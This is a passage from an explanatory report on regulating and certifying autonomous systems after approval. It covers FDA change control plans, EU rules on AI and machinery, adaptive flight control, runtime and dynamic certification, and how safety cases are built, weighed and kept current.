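A record of 56.7 million miles is long enough to compare injury rates. Americans suffered about 77 road injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 44 over that distance. A fleet with the same injury rate would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of nine or fewer injuries, before any allowance for differences between roads.

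Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over the 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 54 per cent chance of causing none. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since many crashes cause both, but software might avoid ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. An event that happens once in 100 million miles, such as a car dragging a pedestrian after a collision, would probably not appear in the record. The record also combines the results of many software versions.

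## Keeping an approved system within its limits as it changes

Regulators can handle change after approval in four main ways. They can freeze the software and review each new version, approve a plan of changes in advance, let the system adjust itself within fixed bounds, or let it check during operation whether its approval still applies. Each option gives the system more freedom than the one before and leaves the regulator less to review before a change takes effect.

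### Freezing the software

Freezing gives the regulator the fullest view, because someone examines every version before it goes into service. Civil aviation works much like this. In their NASA study *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) write that aviation's certification processes are based on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* traces the difficulty of testing adaptive software under DO-178C to a similar assumption, that the software does not adapt.

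A system's surroundings can change even when its software is frozen. If the waste store's managers repaint the containers, the robot's rust-recognition network may start to make more mistakes, and there would be no new software version to trigger a review.

A freeze also delays improvements. Suppose 100 patches of rust appear each month, the approved network misses ten of them, and a retrained one would miss five. During a nine-month review, the robot misses 45 more patches than it would have with the retrained network. The review might still be worth the wait if the new network has a dangerous weakness that the company's tests did not reveal.

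Somebody also has to decide which changes need a review. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer documents smaller changes in its own records and, for devices on the strictest approval route, reports them periodically. A manufacturer that wrongly classes a change as small will therefore release it before the FDA knows about it.

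### Approving a plan of changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan describes changes that a manufacturer wants to make later and how it will check them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the FDA's current, non-binding advice on using the option for AI and replaced the 2024 edition.

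A plan has three parts. For an invented program that looks for broken wrists in X-rays, they might contain:

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the network on more X-rays of adults, taken with the scanner models already approved |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 1,000 broken and 1,000 healthy wrists; release only if the network finds at least 90 per cent of the breaks and wrongly flags at most 15 per cent of the healthy wrists |
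| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | The network may improve on common breaks and get worse on rare ones, so each type has its own pass mark |

If a retrained version finds 92 per cent of the breaks, wrongly flags 12 per cent of the healthy wrists and meets the pass marks for each type, the company can release it at once. If it finds 94 per cent but wrongly flags 18 per cent, the company cannot release it under the plan, because the change is of a permitted kind but failed the protocol. Extending the program to children would need a new submission however well the tests went, because the FDA authorised changes only for adults, and children's bones have growth plates, strips of soft cartilage that can look like breaks.

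The plan can cover updates that people make and updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. Either way, the regulator sees the method and the pass marks beforehand but may not see the new version before it is used on patients. The law lets the FDA require a notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding of draft advice for all devices, a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

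A bad version can still pass by luck. A network that really finds only 89 per cent of breaks has about one chance in six of scoring 90 per cent or more on 1,000 of them. If the company trained ten such networks and tested each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passed would be 84 per cent. If it tested them all on the same images, it would gradually select networks that suited those images. The FDA's 2024 edition recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. This helps with bias and memorised images, but not with repeated attempts. To deal with those, a regulator could require the company to report every failed test, or set the pass mark above the performance the regulator needs.

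The European Union's AI Act also allows for planned changes. A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that its provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

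Because this definition depends on whether a change was planned, a provider that described its changes as "periodic retraining to improve performance" could claim that almost any new version was foreseen. The FDA's preference for a short list of specific changes is a better model. The Act also lets providers carry out the assessment themselves for many high-risk uses, so an authority may not read the plan until it has a reason to ask for it.

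### Adaptive flight control and the loss of X-15-3

Some systems have to adjust faster than any company could issue an update. An aircraft's control surfaces, such as the elevator, have more effect at high speed and in dense air. A control system that moves the elevator by the right amount at low speed may therefore overcorrect repeatedly at high speed, first one way and then the other.

The amount of movement for a given error is called the gain. The conventional solution, gain scheduling, uses a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, which engineers work out and test in advance. A truly adaptive controller instead estimates how the aircraft is responding and adjusts the gain during flight, so it might also cope with conditions the engineers didn't plan for, such as a damaged wing. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that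 controllers that learn in flight were still not in commercial use after five decades of research, and gave certification as the reason.

The crash of X-15-3, one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes, showed why regulators were cautious. The plane's adaptive controller, the MH-96, raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance, the plane drifted off its heading near the top of its climb, at about 266,000 feet, and went into a spin at around five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into a steep dive. But the controller had begun a large oscillation in pitch, and its gain stayed high as the air got denser. The plane broke up and Adams was killed.

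The controller was only one of several causes. Investigators also concluded that Adams had probably become disoriented and misread an instrument. Still, the accident exposed a weakness in the controller's adaptation, even though the aircraft had already flown more than 60 times.

Today, an applicant could cap the gain for each range of air density and have the aircraft return to a fixed gain whenever the control surfaces reach their maximum speed. A safety supervisor could enforce both rules. The regulator would examine the caps and the fallback before approval, but would see the actual adjustments only in flight records, if at all.

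A setting can be within its approved range and still be wrong for the conditions. Suppose the waste-store robot may estimate its own braking deceleration anywhere between 0.5 and 1 m/s², because engineers measured the first value on wet floors and the second on dry ones. If it learns the dry value and then meets a puddle at 0.5 m/s, it will allow 17.5 cm to stop but need 30 cm, and it will hit the container even though both values are permitted. One solution is to let the robot lengthen its stopping distance beyond the wet-floor figure but never shorten it below that figure. This removes the danger but also most of the benefit, since the robot will drive as if every floor were wet.

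### Self-evolving machinery in EU law

EU law will soon impose bounds of this kind on factory robots and other machines. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It sets specific requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must cover hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The control system must also prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. For the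 waste-store robot, a manufacturer could meet the requirement on task and movement space with a fixed map of permitted aisles that the learning software cannot edit.

Before sale, an outside body must assess any machine-learning component that performs a safety function, such as stopping a saw when a hand comes near. The European Parliament's summary lists these components among six higher-risk categories that require such assessment. After sale, the authorities depend on records. The machine must be able to log safety software versions and interventions for five years after each upload, and data on the software's safety-related decisions for one year. A national authority can obtain these logs with a reasoned request, which will probably follow an accident or complaint. If the authority opens its investigation 14 months after a robot's near miss, it may find the list of software versions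 but not the decision data.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that retrains itself in use, but a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze is harder to classify, because it came from machine learning but no longer changes. Its manufacturer has an incentive to argue that the rule does not apply, since it would then avoid this ground for compulsory outside assessment.

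The Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" more narrowly than the AI Act does. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures for the machine's stability or strength. If a factory doubles a robot's speed and has to connect a new person detector to the emergency stop, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it can control the added risk with floor markings and training, it has not, even though the robot is more dangerous than the one the manufacturer assessed.

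The regulation excludes aircraft, most road vehicles and some nuclear machinery. It excludes machines specially designed for or used in a nuclear installation only if compliance may undermine nuclear safety there. Working in a nuclear waste store therefore does not by itself exempt a robot.

### Checking the certificate in operation

The regulator can go further and approve a set of conditions, with the machine checking which of them currently hold. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for systems that connect to each other after they leave the factory, such as a tractor and another company's baler. Each certificate has several guarantees, each depending on conditions that the machines can check when they connect or while they work.

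A ConSert for the waste-store robot might contain three guarantees, with ceiling cameras from another supplier watching for people:

| The robot may | If |
|---|---|
| Drive at up to 1 m/s | The cameras report that the aisle is empty, and today's brake test passed |
| Drive at up to 0.3 m/s | Today's brake test passed |
| Stay on its charger | No conditions |

Engineers and the regulator can examine every row before approval. In operation, the robot only has to find the highest row whose conditions hold. No one has to approve each combination of robot and camera system, as long as the cameras' own certificate supports what they report. The weak point is that the two certificates may not agree. For example, if the camera supplier tested its software only with standing people, the cameras may report that the aisle is empty when someone has collapsed there, even though both companies followed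 their own rules.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), propose a more ambitious design called self-certification, in which the agent itself assesses whether the system "remains within the bounds under which it was certified". The agent relies mainly on a safety model, which contains the assumptions and limits from the original certification, and a self model, which describes the machine's parts and how each should behave. For example, if a sensor should send 20 readings a second and starts sending ten, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and use another one. It is harder for the agent to detect a sensor that sends wrong readings at the expected rate.

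Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. When its health monitor reports a damaged antenna, the agent updates the self model, and a safety monitor warns that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The agent then looks for a way to continue, which may be possible if only the receiving side is broken or another part can do the job. If not, the drone may have to make an emergency landing. Fisher and colleagues expect a system that leaves its bounds to notice and stop the problem getting worse, but not to certify itself again. They present a design but no working system.

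### Dynamic certification

Dynamic certification changes the approved bounds as evidence comes in, whereas self-certification keeps them fixed. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that regulators approve specific pairs of uses and contexts, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and keep revising the list. They compare this to drug approval, where a medicine may start with limited uses under close supervision and gain others later.

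Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or a computer model, before the design is fixed. In transitional testing, engineers run the system in the real world under close control and look for situations where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the approved pairs, with less supervision as confidence grows. A surprise at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

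They demonstrate the early stage on a parcel drone that must land where it is whenever it loses its radio connection. It could land on a delivery robot driving below. At each step, the drone loses the connection with probability p₁ or, if already disconnected, regains it with probability p₂. The mission is to reach the goal without landing on the robot, which they write in temporal logic as "not crash, until goal". They model the streets as a small grid in which the robot moves at random. A probabilistic model checker then finds the drone's best strategy for each pair of probabilities and calculates how often it succeeds.

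The engineers first assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, because both should depend on signal strength. The drone then succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time. If later testing shows that the two differ, that figure no longer holds and the engineers have to return to the model. They might then permit deliveries only where p₁ is at most 0.15, which could allow the suburb but exclude the city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. In a city where the drone can land on roofs, the model yields a strategy that succeeds whatever the probabilities are. But the drone may wait on a roof a very long time for the robot to move away, so the engineers would have to add the drone's battery to the model.

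This is a useful way to find out which measurements matter before anyone builds a drone. But a 93 per cent success rate is far too low for a safety-critical system, and the grid leaves out wind, people and steering errors. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that size is not a problem for their method, because the formal model has to supply only part of the proof and testing supplies the rest. Testing, though, cannot establish very low failure rates in any practical amount of time. They also acknowledge that the law would have to define the stages.

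The Royal Navy has funded research on a similar scheme. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (2024), Spayne, Lacey and colleagues suggest that a military autonomous system should first receive interim accreditation for a particular environment. Full accreditation would follow consistent safe performance, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time. They describe the model as hypothetical and were still testing it through interviews. They do not say how many safe missions would count as consistent. After 100 missions without a failure, the authority could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one mission in 33 fails.

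### Who certifies the certifier

If a system checks whether its own approval still applies, the monitor that does the checking is another piece of software that can be wrong. Defenders of these schemes say engineers can verify the monitor as they would a safety supervisor. Fisher and colleagues propose doing this and also running the whole design through a model checker that makes different parts fail at random.

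Their drone example shows how a mistake could get into the certifier. The self model defines the antenna as working if, and only if, the drone can both send and receive. A broken antenna therefore means only that sending, receiving or both have failed, but the monitor in the example concludes that the drone cannot send. This mistake is a cautious one, and the agent can correct it by finding that sending still works. The reverse mistake, concluding that the drone can send because it can receive, would leave a drone flying with no way to report its position. A proof that the monitor correctly follows its rules would not reveal either mistake, because the fault is in the reasoning behind the rules.

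Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety documents would be very difficult. Someone independent then has to compare each monitor with its source document, which is slow but worthwhile and resembles checking a formula against the Highway Code.

The certifier changes too, because the self model it uses is continually updated to reflect wear and repairs. If these updates gradually make longer stopping distances count as normal, the robot's check may keep passing while its brakes wear out. The regulator can prevent this by freezing the safety model. The self model could then record that the robot now needs 28 cm to stop, but only an approved update could change the 25 cm limit.

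Certification requires an independent body, and a company's own robot cannot be one, however good its monitors are. Self-certification is closer to a pilot's pre-flight checks, which an airline would not accept in place of the aircraft's certificate.

### What happens when a check fails

The approval has to cover what the machine does after failing a check in operation, because it may be in mid-air or halfway down an aisle at the time. If an annual inspection finds a fault, the owner can leave the machine in the workshop.

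If the cameras stop reporting while the robot in the ConSert example above is driving at 1 m/s, its permission to drive faster than 0.3 m/s ends immediately. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.8 seconds and about 56 cm to slow to 0.3 m/s, and until then it is moving faster than any guarantee allows. The engineers can close this gap by requiring each "aisle is empty" report to remain true for at least 0.8 seconds after the cameras send it. To meet this requirement, the cameras also have to watch the doors and side aisles from which someone could walk in.

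The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If the brake test fails 40 metres from the charger, the robot cannot use a return plan that assumes working brakes. It might be able to creep back at 0.1 m/s in about seven minutes, if the engineers have shown that it can stop from that speed by cutting power to the motors. Otherwise it has to stay where it is and wait for a person. Under the Machinery Regulation, losing a wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so manufacturers of the machines it covers cannot rely on sending instructions at that moment.

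In a fleet, the same check may fail on every machine at once. If 200 delivery robots lose the same network, all of them may stop on pavements within a second. Each robot would be complying with its certificate, but together they could block an ambulance. Regulators who assess one machine at a time would miss this risk.

### How small changes add up

A series of individually acceptable changes can produce a system that nobody would have approved, partly because the standard of comparison moves. Many US medical devices gain clearance when the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. But RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA as saying that once it clears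 a modified device in a later submission, that device can become a predicate itself. If reviewers accepted a loss of one percentage point as equivalent each time, a program that once found 90 per cent of broken wrists could find only 80 per cent after ten clearances. The FDA would have reviewed every step, but reviewers could notice the total loss only by looking back beyond the most recent device.

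Changes can also interact. Suppose the waste-store robot's supervisor brakes at a fixed distance of 25 cm from a container, and the approved plan allows two changes. One raises the top speed from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s. The other lets the robot work on damp floors, where its braking deceleration falls from 1 to 0.7 m/s². With the same delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distances are:

| Version | Stopping distance | Stops within 25 cm? |
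|---|---|---|
| As approved | 17.5 cm | Yes |
| Faster only | 24 cm | Yes |
| Damp floors only | 22.9 cm | Yes |
| Both changes | 31.7 cm | No |

A company that tested each change separately against the original robot would pass both changes and then release a robot that hits containers. The protocol should also require tests of the version the company intends to release, with every earlier change included. Ten optional changes give 1,024 possible versions, which is another reason to keep plans short.

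Rare mistakes also accumulate. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous fault that the tests miss, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of 50 updates will do so. Later updates may remove some of these faults by accident, but nobody can rely on that.

The best protection is to compare every new version with both the previous version and the one the regulator approved, and to require a full review when the total change reaches a limit. For the robot, the limit might be a stopping distance 20 per cent longer than the original, or ten updates, whichever comes first. The original tests also go out of date. Photographs of the containers from the year of approval can show whether the rust network has become worse at detecting rust on the old paint, but if the store has since repainted the containers, engineers need new photographs to test it on the new paint.

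## The safety case: how evidence is put to a regulator

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Proofs, test records and change plans each address a narrow question, so applicants use the safety case to explain why together they justify letting the system operate. The developer writes and checks the case, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

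The safety case grew out of dissatisfaction with detailed rules. As Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a British committee observed in the 1970s that prescribing precautions had not made workplaces safe. People complied without thinking, and the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. Operators therefore had to assess their own risks and justify their own precautions. This approach suits autonomous agents because few detailed rules exist for them yet.

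### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the emergency stop fails at most once in 500 demands". The evidence for it might be a record of 1,500 stops without a failure. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Here it requires some statistics and a reason to think that the test stops resemble real ones. The context is the set of conditions the claim covers, such as the robot's top speed and the type of floor. An assumption is something the applicant relies on without proof, for example that nobody enters the store while the robot is working.

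Many applicants draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims as rectangles, reasoning steps as parallelograms and evidence as circles. Diagrams help because safety cases get long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

For the waste-store robot, the top claim might be that it can inspect the store unsupervised with no more than one collision in 5,000 years. Five sub-claims support it:

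| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions: the store stays within the approved conditions, or the robot stops | Site survey, door lock records, tests of the light and aisle-width monitors | The monitors may not detect water on the floor |
| Decisions: the agent never chooses an aisle it believes to be blocked | Model-checking result, with its assumptions listed | The agent's beliefs may be false |
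| **Perception (weakest link): the scanner reports every obstacle in time** | Detection tests on many kinds of object | The store may contain a kind that nobody tested |
| Supervisor: it fails to stop the robot at most once in 500 demands | Stopping-distance calculation, brake tests, 1,500 stops without a failure | It may be needed more than once in ten years |
| Change: every update keeps the other four claims true | Change plan, comparison with the version first approved | An update may alter behaviour that the tests do not cover |

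Perception is the weakest part of the case because the claims about the agent's decisions and about the supervisor both depend on it. Suppose workers hang a clear plastic screen across an aisle. The laser passes through it, so the agent drives on, and the supervisor, which uses the same scanner, doesn't brake. The diagram appears to show two layers of protection, but neither works for this obstacle. The applicant could add a sensor that works differently, such as ultrasound, or ban transparent objects from the store. The ban costs less, but the case then needs evidence that people will obey it.

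### The York methods: SACE and AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York have published guides to building such a case. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the whole system. They divide the top claim in two: the system is safe within its defined operating context, and it remains safe if it leaves that context. Eight stages produce the argument and evidence:

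| Stage | What the applicant works out | Waste-store example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | What the robot does by itself, and in what conditions | The store's description includes what the doors are made of |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Which decisions could cause harm | The robot keeps its speed with a ladder in its path |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How the whole robot must behave to prevent that harm | It must stop before touching any object |
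| 4. Safety requirements | What each part must do | The scanner must report objects within 50 milliseconds |
| 5. Design | Why the design can meet the requirements | The supervisor has its own processor |
| 6. Hazardous failures | What new dangers the design introduces | A power cut might release the brakes |
| 7. Operation outside the context | How the robot notices that it has left its approved conditions, and what it does then | The lights fail, so it stops |
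| 8. Verification | Whether the finished robot meets the requirements | Driving tests in the store |

Stages 4 to 6 repeat at each level of detail, from the whole robot down to its parts. Each time, engineers have to explain why the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones, because a link in a database shows only that somebody connected the two.

Stage 2 differs most from conventional hazard analysis. For each decision, the analysts compare the real state of the world with what the agent believes, then go through the available options. When an object may be in its path, the robot can keep going, slow down, go round or stop. Two real states, two beliefs and four options give 16 combinations, some of them impossible. If the object is there and the robot keeps going, they collide whether or not the robot detected the object. Hawkins and colleagues therefore define the hazard by the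 real state and the decision, and treat a false belief as a possible cause.

Stage 3 can also define a smaller set of conditions that applies after a fault. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed to a safe place.

SACE leaves two hard questions open. Nobody can list every situation that might arise in an open environment such as a city street, so the applicant has to use expert review, simulation and field data to argue that the unlisted ones are few. The method also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. As an example of the difficulty, Hawkins and colleagues cite a consultation by the UK's Law Commission in which none of three proposed standards for self-driving cars got a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver.

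For learned components, SACE refers applicants to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, testing and installation. For the robot's rust-recognition network, engineers would start from the number of rusty containers it could safely miss. They would turn this into a required detection rate and a list of pictures to collect, keep the test pictures away from the training team, and check the network again on the robot.

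*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component in a system that brakes for pedestrians. It reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence, which is a lot to produce for one component. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the component beforehand on labelled examples. An applicant whose robot retrains itself in the store would need additional arguments.

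### UL 4600 and the absence of pass marks

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists topics that a safety case must address, such as maintenance, misuse and interaction with people. An applicant generally has to justify leaving out a relevant item. The standard does not prescribe a design or test method, or set pass marks such as a maximum collision rate or minimum test mileage.

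An assessor using UL 4600 can object that a robot's safety case omits dust on the scanner, but the standard doesn't specify whether one missed obstacle in 1,000 is too many. The applicant must propose a figure, and the regulator must accept or reject it. This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that covers many kinds of product, but two companies could follow it equally well and accept very different risks.

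SACE and UL 4600 work well together. SACE derives hazards by analysing one system's decisions, so it may miss a danger the analysts don't think of. UL 4600's checklist adds what other people have learned, though applicants may start ticking off items without thinking, as they did under the old workplace rules.

### Looking for reasons the argument is wrong

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater for this claim is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

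A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. If the waste-store robot hit a ladder in a trial last week, the claim that it detects every obstacle is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If all 1,500 test obstacles were cardboard boxes, the claim might still be true, but the tests give little reason to believe it.

Teams often forget why they dismissed a defeater. An engineer might dismiss transparent screens as a concern because the store has none, and two years later a manager who has never heard of the issue might install one. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card that records who raised each defeater, where it applies, how the team resolved it and when the team should reconsider it. They derived the card's contents from 46 papers and tried it on two case studies. They have not yet tested whether teams that use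 the cards miss fewer problems.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0. Each claim should follow logically from the sub-claims beneath it, and the team must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want the result to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment.

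They also separate what a test measured from what it means. "The scanner detected all the test objects" is a measurement, while "the scanner detects the objects found in the store" is the claim the applicant needs. To judge how well evidence E discriminates between a true claim C and a false one, they suggest measures such as

**log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]**

Suppose a good scanner would pass a test with large boxes 99 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely with a good scanner as with a bad one, so it is very weak evidence that the robot's scanner is good. Suppose the test also includes glass, wire mesh and thin cables, and a good scanner would still pass 99 per cent of the time but a bad one only 5 per cent. A pass is then about 20 times as likely with a good scanner, so it is much stronger evidence.

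The method leaves the final judgement to people. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to a case about cyber misuse of AI and notes that practitioners must choose their own confidence thresholds. Two competent assessors could follow every step and still disagree on whether the doubt about untested objects is negligible.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers propose settling such disagreements by calculation. An assessor assigns a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these into a figure for confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques of this kind. Only two came with any empirical assessment, and most proponents relied on an example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway found that nine of the twelve gave an implausible answer in at least one case.

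One technique calculates confidence that a computation is correct as the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the program meets it. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a completely wrong specification scores 50 per cent. The score should be close to zero, because the program certainly does the wrong thing.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier formulas had a different fault, which was that a detailed argument could score worse than a vague one. One formula multiplied the confidence in the sub-claims. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the robot's five sub-claims, the top claim gets 77 per cent (0.95⁵). If each sub-claim rests on five more, all at 95 per cent, the figure falls to 28 per cent (0.95²⁵). Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these formulas for general use. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several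 sub-claims. For instance, when testing and code analysis support the same claim in different ways, the combination can raise confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the number as secondary to the logic and the search for defeaters. They give examples of harm from both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers were worried about the seals.

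It could be useful to calculate which sub-claim about the waste-store robot contributes the most doubt. A regulator should be much more cautious about approving the robot on the grounds that its total was 96 per cent and the threshold was 95.

### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and give less attention to contrary evidence. In her view, engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

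*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, proposes searching for defeaters and building "countercases" that argue for the opposite conclusion. This answers the objection only if the people searching for defeaters want to find serious ones. A team with a delivery date has good reason to raise defeaters that it can easily refute, so an independent group with access to the robot should do at least part of the search.

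In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Its authors had missed dangers that a careful analysis should have found.

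Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them, and recommended short, readable ones written by people who know the system. But a safety case for a complex agent is hard to keep short, and length makes review worse. Yu and colleagues describe reviewers who have to find the argument in hundreds of pages and may check the presentation instead of the content.

There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopts them doesn't settle the question, because equipment, training and inspection usually change at the same time. Supporters can fairly reply that the alternatives also lack such evidence, since nobody has measured how much DO-178C's 71 objectives reduce failures. Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment in which they plant faults in a system, give one group of assessors a safety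 case and another group the same evidence without the argument, and count the faults each group finds.

### Keeping the case current

A safety case can become wrong while the system is in service. Troubitsyna and colleagues want tools that re-evaluate cases quickly enough to keep up with frequent software releases. They also describe a split between researchers who treat the argument as a model that a computer can evaluate and those who treat it as a way for people to communicate and would keep the calculations separate.

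*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with a robot much like the one in the waste store. The robot visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A safety wrapper slows it when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a second. Whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of properties, a program reruns the model checker Prism and rebuilds the matching part of the safety case, with one sub-claim for each property.

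In the full design, monitors would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed or confidence in it dropped below a set level, such as 0.95. Each claim would also carry an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence, so engineers could plan the work. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that runs before deployment, and engineers still insert the links to the monitors by hand.

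Automatic rebuilding prevents copying errors, but it can also preserve mistakes in the formulas. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's caution mode. The formula they print is:

```
P>=1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)]
```

This guarantees only that the robot will at some point be in caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored the next ten would satisfy it. A separate check requires each radiation reading to lead to the right speed command, which is closer to what a regulator would want.

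Evidence from operation can also change a number in the safety case. Suppose the case for the waste-store robot puts the scanner's miss rate at one in 1,000 encounters with obstacles, based on one miss in about 1,000 tests. In the first year of operation, the robot encounters 500 obstacles and the scanner misses three. The tests and the first year together give four misses in about 1,500 encounters, or one in 375. A supervisor that relies on this scanner can no longer meet its limit of one failure in 500 demands, so the claim has to be reopened.

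*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) similarly updates confidence in a claim using indicators measured during operation. One practical difficulty is that a scanner cannot report the obstacles it missed, so another source, such as a bumper switch, has to detect them. *CUBICS* (2026) also points out that most monitors report only whether the system has violated a limit, and that the system may not be able to identify its operating conditions with certainty. If the robot can't detect whether the floor is wet, engineers don't know whether a long stop counts against the wet-floor claim or the dry-floor one.

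### Language models as authors and reviewers

Writing and updating a case by hand can take months, which makes language models attractive. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes using them to draft cases for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a statement in an FAA roadmap that AI could generate certification documents automatically.

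Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, raises a possible drawback of using AI to write assurance cases, which is that people sometimes produce a good case because they struggled with it. An engineer who has to explain why the scanner tests are sufficient may realise as she writes that nobody tested a transparent object. She may not notice the gap if a model writes a fluent explanation for her.

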